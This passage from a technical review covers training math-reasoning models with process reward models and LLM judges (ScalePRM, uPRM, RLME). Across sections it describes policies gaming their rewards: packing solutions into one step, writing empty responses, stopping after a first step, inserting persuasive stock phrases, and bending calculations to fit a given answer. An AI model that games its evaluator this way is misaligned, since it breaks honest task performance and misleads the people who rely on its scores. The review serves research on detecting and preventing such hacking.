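Selective advantage increased the number of steps even more, although its formula contains no step average. According to the team, PRM-CoT had trouble evaluating very long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. Nearly every step in an accepted solution therefore kept its advantage, and the selection had almost no effect. In rejected solutions, only the steps marked wrong are discouraged, so adding steps can spare a failed solution most of the penalty. If the judge marks one step wrong, a fifth of a five-step solution receives the negative advantage, compared with a fortieth of a 40-step solution.

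The team controlled this growth with penalties on the step count. Selective advantage then gave the best result of the four rewards, and the blended reward was still the worst.

### Packing everything into one step

The global step reward caused the opposite problem. *RL Tango* divides each step's reward by the number of steps to avoid rewarding the policy for writing more or fewer of them, so a fully correct solution earns a total of 1 regardless of its step count. But in the ScalePRM runs without step penalties, the policy ended up putting its whole solution inside a single pair of step tags.

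The team attributes this to the reward for each step, which is 1 in a one-step solution but is divided among the steps of a longer one. Since the totals are equal, this division can matter only because GRPO normalizes the rewards step by step. For example, in a group of two fully correct solutions, one with five steps and one with a single step, each of the five steps earns 0.2 and the single step earns 1.0. These six rewards have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

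| Solution | Reward per step | Normalized, per step | Step advantage at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct steps | 0.2 | −0.45 | −2.24 |
| One correct step | 1.0 | +2.24 | +2.24 |

Training discourages every step of the longer solution, and the first step most of all, even though both solutions are correct and dividing by the step count was meant to treat them alike. The division leaves each correct step in a long solution with only a small fraction as its reward, which falls below the average.

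The judge made the problem worse because, even when given a single tagged step, PRM-CoT divided the text into several parts and labelled each one. The first label was usually "correct", so the policy could get the full step reward for a sound opening, whatever came later.

*RL Tango*'s formula has this weakness too, but its step reward had a weight of at most 0.1, and the rest of the reward came from the answer check. In ScalePRM, step penalties again prevented the exploit, but they require the developer to decide how many steps a solution should have. *RL Tango* had divided by the step count to leave that choice to the policy.

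Detecting the exploits would be harder on problems without known answers. With appended problems, the reward was perfect, and the collapse was visible on benchmarks with answer keys. A developer training on unsolved problems would have to read the rollouts or watch for warning signs, such as a sudden change in length or step count, or a perfect reward on competition problems after 100 steps.

### How solid the lead is

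Each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With greedy decoding, PRM-CoT's policy solved one more problem than the answer-checked policy on each exam (nine against eight in 2024, six against five in 2025). The two AIMEs and AMC 2023, another small set, account for two-thirds of its 3.5-point average lead. The lead is smaller on the larger benchmarks, at 1.7 points on MATH-500, 2.7 on OlympiadBench and 2.6 on MinervaMath.

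Chance can easily produce a difference of one problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that a model's accuracy on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can lead to different conclusions, and recommends statistical tests when using such small sets.

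The average over 16 samples is therefore the better evidence. On AIME 2025, PRM-CoT's policy succeeded in 109 of 480 attempts, and the answer-checked policy in 76. This difference is too large to attribute to chance in sampling, but it depends on only 30 problems, and an advantage on three or four of them could produce it. Taking more samples also doesn't account for luck in training, since a second run with either the same judge or the answer check would produce a somewhat different policy.

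Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with one greedy attempt per problem. The answer-checked policy scores 83.7% on MATH-500, but a single attempt at each of 500 problems can give only multiples of 0.2%. AMC 2023 has 40 problems according to *A Sober Look*, so scores should be multiples of 2.5%, but the table includes 59.1% and 66.3%. The team may have used a larger AMC set or averaged several runs. Without AMC, the overall lead falls from 3.5 points to 2.7.

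The policy may also have seen some of the tests before. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Memorized problems would raise the scores of both policies, so they don't obviously favour the judge. AIME 2025 is the test of the six that the policy is least likely to have seen, because the competition took place after the Qwen2.5 models were released. It is also where PRM-CoT has its largest lead over 16 samples.

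All of the evidence comes from one policy model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and this is its biggest gap. In their later study of weak supervision, Rahman and colleagues trained the same model on eight graph puzzles, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21 points. A model that gains so much mathematics from so little training may also learn unusually well despite a judge's mistakes. Llama models got worse in that study under amounts of label noise that Qwen models tolerated on mathematics, so a Llama run would be a much harder test for ScalePRM. This reliance on Qwen is typical of the field. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

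The experiments also cover only mathematics, which the team chose because its answers make a comparison possible. The team hopes to extend the method to creative writing, ethical reasoning and complex planning. Those areas have no answer-checked run to compare against and no ProcessBench for testing the judge beforehand, and the format rules would also need to be replaced.

### Why a noisy judge might beat exact answers

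Random mistakes can't explain the lead. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong solutions that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right ones that it rejects. If the mistakes depend on nothing except whether the solution is right, the average reward still separates right from wrong solutions, but the difference shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A judge that accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 15% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.65. Gupta and Joshi found that noise of this kind mostly slows learning and sometimes also lowers the final accuracy. Such noise adds no information, so if the lead is real, some of the judge's disagreements with the answer check must have helped the policy. The paper shows that training with the judge's verdicts gave a better policy in this set-up, but not which disagreements were responsible. There are at least three plausible candidates.

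The most attractive explanation is that the judge rejects correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Withholding the reward from lucky guesses could steer the policy toward methods that work more often. The judge could also pass on some of what it learned from Qwen3-32B, the larger model that labelled its training data, whereas the answer-checked policy had no such help. The ORM's weak results fit the first explanation, but they fit others equally well, because writing out the checks may simply make a verdict more accurate.

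PRM-CoT's lead may instead come from mistakes in the answer check. Rules that compare answers often reject correct ones because of their format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2, and a language model is less likely to make this mistake. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. In another, 38.5% of the responses that a checker had rejected were correct, and repairing such errors raised the trained policy's accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. That gain of 2.6 points is close to PRM-CoT's lead. But a third study gained only 0.8 points by replacing a standard checker with a far more accurate one.

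When all 16 rollouts for a problem are wrong, the answer check provides no signal, but the judge may still provide one because it sometimes accepts one or two of them by mistake. If the accepted solutions are nearly right, the mistake acts as partial credit, and VeriGate's results suggest that ranking failed solutions can help. But the policy may instead learn to write solutions that only look convincing, if those are the ones the judge accepts. The appended problems are an extreme case of this, and they also started with the judge accepting wrong solutions.

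To find out why training with the judge worked better, mathematicians could read a few hundred of the rollouts on which the judge and the answer check disagreed. If the judge mostly rejected lucky guesses, the advantage came from its step-by-step checking. If it mostly accepted correct answers that the answer check had rejected for their unusual format, a better answer checker might close the gap without any judge.

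## uPRM: step scores from a model's own token probabilities

ScalePRM needed about a million written checks to label its solutions. In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, proposed a way to get labels without written checks. Their method, uPRM (unsupervised process reward model), shows a solution to a general language model and measures the probability the model assigns to a "+" or a "−" after each step. It then uses these probabilities to train a scorer that outputs a number for each step. The scorer is therefore a discriminative PRM and not a step judge, although its labels come from an ordinary language model.

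The method uses no known answers, either to train the scorer or to reward the policy. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* also trains a scorer without step labels, but the training requires knowing whether each solution's final answer was right.

### Scoring each possible first error

For a solution with $T$ steps, the first wrong step could be any of them, or there could be no error. To score the possibility that step $j$ is the first wrong one, the method inserts a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after step $j$. If $p_t$ is the probability of "+" after step $t$, counting only the two symbols, the score is

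$$S(j) = \log(1-p_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t .$$

The score for no error is the sum of $\log p_t$ over all the steps. Suppose a solution has three steps, with probabilities of "+" of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3:

| First wrong step | Calculation | Score | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | log 0.1 | −2.30 | 10% |
| Step 2 | log 0.9 + log 0.2 | −1.71 | 18% |
| Step 3 | log 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.7 | −0.69 | 50% |
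| None | log 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.3 | −1.53 | 22% |

The third step is most likely to be the first error. Steps after the first error don't affect the score, so there is no need to judge whether a step that builds on a mistake is itself wrong.

Choosing the highest-scoring position works poorly on its own. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the teacher, it averages 37.2 on ProcessBench. The same model scored 52.2 when the ScalePRM team prompted it to find errors.

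### Scoring several solutions together

Language models often judge more reliably when they see several cases at once. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore put about 13 solutions into one long prompt, each with a proposed first error. The marks on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones, and the joint score is the average of the individual scores.

With six steps per solution, 13 solutions have about 97 billion combinations of first errors, too many to try. The team instead trains the scorer by reinforcement learning. The scorer starts as a copy of the teacher with a small set of added weights. It reads each solution separately and proposes a first error, and training reinforces proposals that raise the joint score. The training solutions come from PRM800K, without its human labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, whereas StepWiser's labelling took about 14 days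 on eight older ones.

A scorer could exploit joint scoring, in the same way that a policy exploits a judge, by giving every solution the same label, either "no error" or "wrong from the first step". If the prompt marks twelve solutions as entirely correct, the teacher tends to mark the thirteenth the same way, whatever its mathematics, so uniform labels can get a very high joint score.

The correction is a penalty that applies when more than 75% of a batch has one of those two labels, with longer solutions counting slightly more. In a batch of 13 equally long solutions, nine can have these labels without a penalty, but a tenth triggers it. The team also rewards the scorer for keeping its predictions spread over several positions. With the smallest reward they tried, the scorer reached the highest joint scores but became almost certain of every prediction within 400 updates, so they chose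 a larger reward.

The penalty assumes that a sizable share of solutions go wrong after the first step. If nine in ten solutions were correct, it would penalize accurate labels. Changing the threshold made no significant difference on PRM800K, but a developer moving to a new field without labels couldn't easily check the assumption.

Training raised the ProcessBench average from 37.2 to 48.4. The gain was largest on the hardest problems, where accuracy at finding the first error rose from 19% to 34%. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring, but the baseline lacked both joint scoring and training, so it would be fairer to compare against a scorer trained on solutions scored one at a time. The new average is still well below ScalePRM's 67.5 and slightly below what the untrained teacher achieved when prompted to find errors.

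### Rewarding the weakest step

To turn step scores into a reward, the team used PURE, a method that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, designed for discriminative PRMs. In place of a sum of step scores, which a policy can raise by adding easy steps, PURE uses the lowest score:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.6, −0.5, 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
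| Padded | the same, plus six easy steps at 0.5 each | 3.9 | −0.5 |

Padding more than quadruples the sum without fixing the mistake, but the minimum stays the same. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring step of a solution with $n$ steps and scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In the original solution, the first three steps get −0.5 and the fourth gets nothing. Training discourages the path that led to the mistake and ignores what came afterwards. In practice, PURE replaces each score with a weighted one,

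$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\, r_i ,$$

and adds these up as usual. With $\tau = 0.1$, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score, and both solutions in the table come to about −0.50.

Cheng and colleagues tested the rule with a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, which scored 57.5 on ProcessBench. When they summed the step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at step 25. The PRM gave high scores to planning, so the policy learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it. By step 80, its average on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum score instead, the policy reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer checking, and training lasted until step 270.

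At that point the policy learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without seeing what follows, so it can't tell that the solution ends there. In every run that relied on the PRM alone, the policy eventually hacked the reward. (ScalePRM's judges read the whole response before scoring it, which should make this exploit harder.)

Using the minimum also gives the model an incentive to write fewer steps, because every extra step is another chance of a low score. If each step independently has a 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, compared with 5% for a one-step solution. Cheng and colleagues saw policies put everything into a single step. They traced this to how they had calculated the group average and changed the calculation, but the incentive created by the minimum remains.

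The best result came from adding answer checks on 10% of the problems, which kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the five-point lead over answer checking comes from AMC 2023, where the policy solved nine more of the 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is 0.6 points. The stability of the run is therefore better evidence for adding a few known answers than the lead in average score.

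### Training results for three policies

Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen policies with PURE on the harder problems in the MATH training set, for 532 updates and with three random seeds per setting. They compared uPRM with answer checking and with a twin scorer, trained on the same solutions but with PRM800K's human labels. These are accuracies in percent:

| Policy | Reward | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench | Average |
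|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer check | 74.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 47.7 |
| | uPRM* | 73.2 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answer check | 80.1 | 35.9 | 41.8 | 52.6 |
| | uPRM | 82.9 | 37.9 | 42.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answer check | 70.0 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
| | Human-labelled twin* | 74.7 | 27.8 | 35.0 | 45.8 |
| | uPRM | 73.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 | 47.3 |

\* Last checkpoint before reward hacking.

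The table has no row for uPRM's human-labelled counterpart with the two larger policies, because they hacked its reward too quickly to produce a model worth testing. uPRM did better than answer checking in eight of the nine comparisons, though some of the gaps are small. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 2.8-point difference on MATH-500 is well outside the variation between seeds, but the 0.3-point difference on OlympiadBench is not.

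Much of the largest lead, 4.1 points for the smallest policy, comes from a weak baseline. Cheng and colleagues also trained these three policies with answer checks, in nearly the same set-up, and their averages on the same three benchmarks were 49.1%, 52.7% and 46.0%. uPRM scores half a point lower than this on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.6 points higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.3 points higher on the smallest policy. The comparison slightly favours answer checking, because Cheng and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. Overall, uPRM seems to roughly match answer checking.

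In the same paper, a human-labelled PRM took the policies to 51.5%, 54.9% and 46.0%, again at the best checkpoint, and the first two scores are higher than uPRM's. uPRM's main advantage is that two of its three policies completed the run without anyone having to stop it.

Every policy here comes from the Qwen2.5 family, but the comparison omits random rewards and majority voting, the two controls needed to interpret gains on Qwen models. The scorer is also a Qwen2.5 model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), which also takes its reward from a second model's token probabilities, recommends a scorer from a different family because the scorer's biases should then be harder for the policy to exploit.

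### How the policies hacked each scorer

| Policy | With the human-labelled twin | With uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | around update 30 | around update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | before update 50 | no hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | after several hundred updates | no hacking in 532 updates |

With the human-labelled twin, every policy ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which the scorer rated at about 0.65. One policy later switched to continuing the instructions, writing sentences about when to box the final answer.

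Trained with uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write a correct first step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$, it split the equation into its two cases, then stopped. uPRM scored this 0.99. Gadetsky and colleagues call this kind of hacking milder because the step is correct and relevant, but the model no longer answers the question, so its accuracy is still lost. PURE's set-up had no format reward. A rule like ScalePRM's, which requires exactly one boxed answer, would probably have blocked both exploits.

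Adding answer checks on 10% of the problems did not help the way it had in the earlier study. All three policies still hacked the human-labelled twin, one of them sooner than without the checks, and Qwen2.5-7B still hacked uPRM. The two studies used the same learning rate and the same share of known answers in these mixed runs, so the scorers probably explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues' PRM learned from the same human labels as the twin but started from a mathematics-specialized model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it lasted 270 steps, compared with at most 50 for the twin, although its run used half the learning rate. Part of uPRM's advantage may therefore be due to the twin being unusually easy to hack.

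The two scorers differ in both their labels and their training method, since one learned by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. To separate the effects of these differences, Gadetsky and colleagues had uPRM label the PRM800K solutions and trained a third scorer to imitate those labels. When they used this third scorer to reward Qwen2.5-7B, the empty responses disappeared, so they conclude that the labels matter more than the training method.

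The policy did hack the third scorer by writing its whole solution as one long step. The team treats this as nearly the same behaviour that uPRM had produced. But in their example the long step is a complete solution with the right answer, while the policy trained on uPRM stopped after its first step and gave no answer. So the labels explain why the empty responses went away, but they don't fully explain how a policy exploits uPRM. The experiment also used only Qwen2.5-7B and does not explain why the two mathematics policies never hacked uPRM.

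### Choosing when to stop

Some of these results depend on stopping training before the hacking began. The uPRM row for Qwen2.5-7B comes from the last checkpoint before that point. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 updates, so this policy had probably completed a fifth of the planned training or less, while the policy trained with answer checks completed all of it. One run that combined uPRM's human-labelled counterpart with answer checks failed before its first checkpoint, and the reported average excludes it.

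A developer without an answer key could easily have noticed the hacking in these runs, because response length fell sharply while the reward and the drift from the original model jumped. Cheng and colleagues identified hacking partly by using known answers to see that accuracy fell while the PRM's reward rose.

It would be harder to tell when slower forms of hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested, in six controlled runs, whether AI agents could find when hacking began using only the rollouts, the scoring criteria and the visible scores. General-purpose coding agents often recognized that hacking had occurred but placed its start too early or too late, and a purpose-built detection agent did better. Stopping training when a detector fires can work. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*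 (2025), which concerns training on human preferences, it gave better policies than a penalty on drift. A fair test of uPRM would require choosing such a stopping rule before training and reporting whatever checkpoint it selected.

### Why a modest error-finder can train well

uPRM misses the first error in more than half of ProcessBench's flawed solutions, yet it trained policies about as well as exact answers did. Part of the explanation is that blaming the wrong step, which earns no credit on ProcessBench, matters little under PURE. If the first error is in step five and the scorer gives its lowest score to step four, the solution still gets a low reward, and the only difference is that the blame covers four steps instead of five.

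As with TIPS, how well a scorer chooses among finished solutions doesn't depend much on its ProcessBench score. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten scorers each pick the best of eight solutions to every problem. Their average accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, including those of two scorers with ProcessBench scores of 31.5 and 56.5. uPRM reached 60.1% and its counterpart trained on human labels reached 60.0%, while perfect choices would have given 69.1%.

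The size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are right. One scorer gives every right solution 0.52 and every wrong one 0.50. Another gives 0.9 to the solutions it accepts and 0.1 to the rest, but is wrong about one solution in five. The first scorer ranks the solutions perfectly, but its average scores for right and wrong solutions differ by only 0.02. The second scorer's averages differ by 0.48 despite its mistakes. PURE subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so on average the second scorer pushes the policy toward right solutions 24 times as strongly.

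*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The time needed to improve a policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the rewards across the policy's outputs to the same prompt. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may give nearly equal rewards to another policy's outputs.

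They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preference data, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. The model improved more slowly with a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but had little variance than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the team built the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model to demonstrate this effect. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

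The choice of outputs used to measure accuracy also matters. In the same experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the policy's own were poor at training it and tended to cause reward hacking. ProcessBench consists entirely of other models' outputs. A fixed test can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong solutions fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

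*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a wrong score usually does little harm to training if it is below the policy's average reward or concerns an output the policy rarely writes. A score that is too low can even help if it keeps the policy from settling for a mediocre solution. In one experiment, a policy had to satisfy two constraints, one much easier than the other. Giving half the reward for each could leave it satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. PURE's minimum similarly gives no partial credit for the good steps in a flawed solution. But even when Shang and Strauss's team adjusted their accuracy measure for harmless errors, its correlation with training results stayed below 0.4.

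Accuracy still matters, particularly in long runs. Razin and colleagues found that training on imperfect reward models stops improving the true reward sooner, and can eventually reduce it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to program while randomly reversing all the rewards in some groups of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within about a point of normal training, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. When a language model predicted the test results instead, the policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests, with one run per judge. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports steadily worse results in mathematics as the share of wrong labels rises.

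uPRM's results don't show that a less accurate scorer trains better, because the published ProcessBench results leave out its human-labelled twin. The nearest comparison is with Cheng and colleagues' PRM, which scored nine points higher than uPRM on ProcessBench but which Qwen2.5-Math-7B hacked at step 270. A developer choosing between two scorers would learn more by testing both on the policy's own rollouts, including some from partway through training, and by checking what each gives to an empty response or a solution that stops after its first step.

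## RLME: using the judge's probability of "Yes" as the reward

uPRM reads a model's probabilities after every step of a solution. Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (RLME) reads one probability at the end. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts show a judge the problem and the whole solution, ask "Is the answer correct?", and reward the policy according to how likely the judge is to reply "Yes". They call this a *meta-question* because the same wording works for every problem, unlike "Is the answer 5?"

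### How the reward works

With several judges and several questions, the reward is

$$r = \sum_{j,k} v_j\, w_k \log p_{j,k}.$$

Judge $j$ assigns probability $p_{j,k}$ to the wanted reply to question $k$. The developer sets the judge weights $v_j$ and question weights $w_k$ in advance. If a single judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether the answer is correct (weight 1) and 0.6 when asked whether the reasoning is consistent (weight 0.5), the reward is $\log 0.8 + 0.5 \log 0.6 \approx -0.48$, compared with a maximum of zero.

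Like GRPO, RLME compares rollouts of the same problem. It subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the spread. With one question and four rollouts, the advantages might be:

| Probability of "Yes" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.11 | +1.03 |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | +0.91 |
| 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.07 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.86 |

Because the reward is logarithmic, a probability of "Yes" near zero lowers it much more than a moderately low probability does. The judge rates the third solution as probably incorrect, but training hardly discourages it because the fourth solution's reward is so much lower.

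A graded reward also separates rollouts whose answers are all right or all wrong, though perhaps only by their style.

RLME gives one reward per solution, and its judge answers without writing anything first. ScalePRM's most successful run also gave one reward per solution, so leaving out step rewards may do little harm. But ScalePRM's judge wrote out a check of every step before that reward was given. RLME's judge takes little compute to run, and the policy can't raise the reward just by changing how it divides its work into steps.

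*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of an error that such a judge can miss. A policy correctly worked out that it had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked for a plain yes or no, scored the solution at 0.82. A judge that redid the last sum would have caught the mistake.

### From 30% to over 90% on grade-school problems

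In the main experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and used the model as its own judge. The judge's prompt included the final answer a program had extracted from the solution, but not the true answer. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Over six trials, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained the same way but with answer checks.

The starting figure greatly understates what the model could already do. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the same base model solves 87.8% of GSM8K when its prompt contains four worked examples. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) measured only 27.0% on easy English problems, so scores this low are not unusual for the model under other test conditions. Most of RLME's gain therefore probably came from the model learning to present its answers properly. The judge's prompt encouraged this because it included an instruction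 to treat an answer as incorrect if its formatting made it impossible to find.

Rewarding only the format raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 55.3% in *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Rentschler and Roberts report no run with format rewards or random rewards. Their result shows that a self-judged reward can bring out an ability about as quickly as an answer check, but it is much weaker evidence that the reward taught the model mathematics.

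They then trained five different policies with a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base as the judge, and the policies reached very different accuracies. Changing the judge mattered less when Qwen3-4B-Base was the policy. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. The same pattern would appear if training mostly brought out abilities each policy already had, since even a mediocre judge could then be good enough.

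Freezing the judge made little difference when it was a copy of the policy. An unfrozen judge shares the policy's weights and changes at every update, but RLME trains only on the text of the solutions, so it never directly rewards the model for judging itself leniently.

A bigger concern with self-judging is that the judge shares the policy's misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. They therefore overrate weaker models, especially those from their own family, and a policy that judges itself is the extreme case of this.

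### Stock phrases and a panel of judges

With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to self-judging and trained for much longer, accuracy also eventually collapsed, while the reward kept rising.

The policy had learned to write text that made the judge more likely to answer "Yes". It repeated its final answer many times or added phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one example, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs $18 for free delivery. The policy gave 12 as its answer before doing any work, then misstated the order's total as $18 and calculated 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

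The team next tried a panel of judges, hoping they would have different weaknesses. The panel consisted of the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities of "Yes". With this average, a very low probability from even one judge greatly reduces the reward. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found patterns of writing that most of the judges scored highly.

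*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a formula for how much a panel is worth when its members make the same mistakes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. At the correlation of 0.39 measured among the paper's nine judges, a panel of four, like RLME's, is equivalent to only 1.8 independent votes. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. They were classifying ordinary text that was not optimized to fool them. Training pushes a policy toward the mistakes its judges share, so a panel may be even less reliable as a reward.

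### Known answers in 1% of the judge's prompts

Giving the judge the correct answers to some training problems did prevent the collapse. For these problems, the team added the correct number to the judge's prompt before asking the usual question. Accuracy stayed stable through the long run when 10% of problems included the answer, and slipped only slightly when 1% did.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor what the judge counts as correct. But the judge doesn't learn directly from the answers, because RLME doesn't train on the judge's prompts. More likely, the anchored problems keep the policy from gaining reward by cheating, though their experiments don't test this.

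Because the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", a few large penalties can outweigh many small gains. As a hypothetical example, suppose a stock phrase leads the policy to stop calculating and give wrong answers. On an ordinary problem, the phrase raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, which adds 0.04 to the reward. On an anchored problem, the judge can detect that the numbers don't match, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.01, which lowers the reward by 4.55. Over 100 problems with one anchor, the phrase gains 4.08 and loses 4.55, for a net loss. If the reward were the probability itself, the phrase would gain 3.96 and lose only 0.94.

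This depends on the policy using the same trick on every problem. The policy's input doesn't show which problems are anchored, because the true answer appears only in the judge's prompt. The anchors penalize only wrong answers, so the policy could keep using its stock phrases as long as it still solved the problems.

Known answers have also helped in other partly labelled training. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, reward policies with a judge's probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They trained two small policies for SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. One collapsed when trained on this reward alone, but neither did when half the training signal came from answer checks on labelled problems. *TraPO* (2025) reports nearly matching the performance of fully labelled training with 10% of the labels, and *GeoMin*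 (2026) reports surpassing it with the same share.

A small share of known answers doesn't always prevent reward hacking, though, since answer checks on 10% of problems did not stop Qwen2.5-7B from hacking uPRM. RLME's problems were easy enough that nearly every anchored group would contain correct solutions to reinforce. On problems the policy can't solve, every rollout in an anchored group would be wrong, so the true answer would give the policy little to learn from.

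### Asking about the reasoning

The wording of the question can change what the policy learns. Rentschler and Roberts added a second question about whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, and gave the judge the measured length. Solutions became almost half as long, with no significant loss of accuracy.

Another experiment tested whether a policy would work out an answer or merely justify the one it was given. During training, each problem came with its correct answer. For the test, the team replaced this with a random wrong answer. Policies trained with answer checks, or with the question "Is the answer correct?", had learned to rely heavily on the supplied answer. In one problem, a program has 60 downloads in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The policy correctly calculated a total of 366, but the prompt gave 540,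 so it changed the third month from 126 to 300 to reach that total.

For another policy, the team instead asked whether the whole solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. That policy reached over 80% accuracy in the test despite the misleading answers.

This result shows that a judge can reward sound reasoning without scoring separate steps. It doesn't show that a judge is generally better than answer checking, because the team deliberately put the answer in the prompt, which made copying it the easiest way to earn the reward. The run was also too short to show whether the policy would eventually learn to write arguments that only look logical.

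The paper's final experiment moves to reading comprehension. FaithEval's counterfactual questions test whether a model answers from a supplied text even when the text contradicts common knowledge. The team trained on 1,600 examples from other reading datasets, using either exact matches with known answers or a combination of exact matches and judge questions. These are accuracies in percent:

| Training | Reading datasets | FaithEval |
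|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 28.2 |
| Exact match | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Exact match and judge | 57.0 | 70.4 |

The judge's questions improved faithfulness to the text but reduced accuracy on the original datasets. Nearly two-thirds of that loss came from DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. One question was whether the solution used only information from the text, so the judge may have penalized calculated answers.

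Every training example in the experiment had a known answer, which Rentschler and Roberts used in the exact-match reward and showed to the judge in one of its questions. The FaithEval gain is therefore evidence for adding judge questions to labelled training, although they present the experiment as a step beyond tasks with labels. The paper has no comparable test of training without labels outside mathematics.

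### A signal from another model family

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* dispenses with the question as well. A frozen model from another family, called the verifier, reads the policy's response, and the reward for each token is

$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is how strongly the verifier $\pi_\phi$ would have predicted token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the preceding text. (When the two models split text into different tokens, the method matches them up by character.) Self-certainty measures how confident the policy is in its own writing, while this measures how expected that writing is to someone else.

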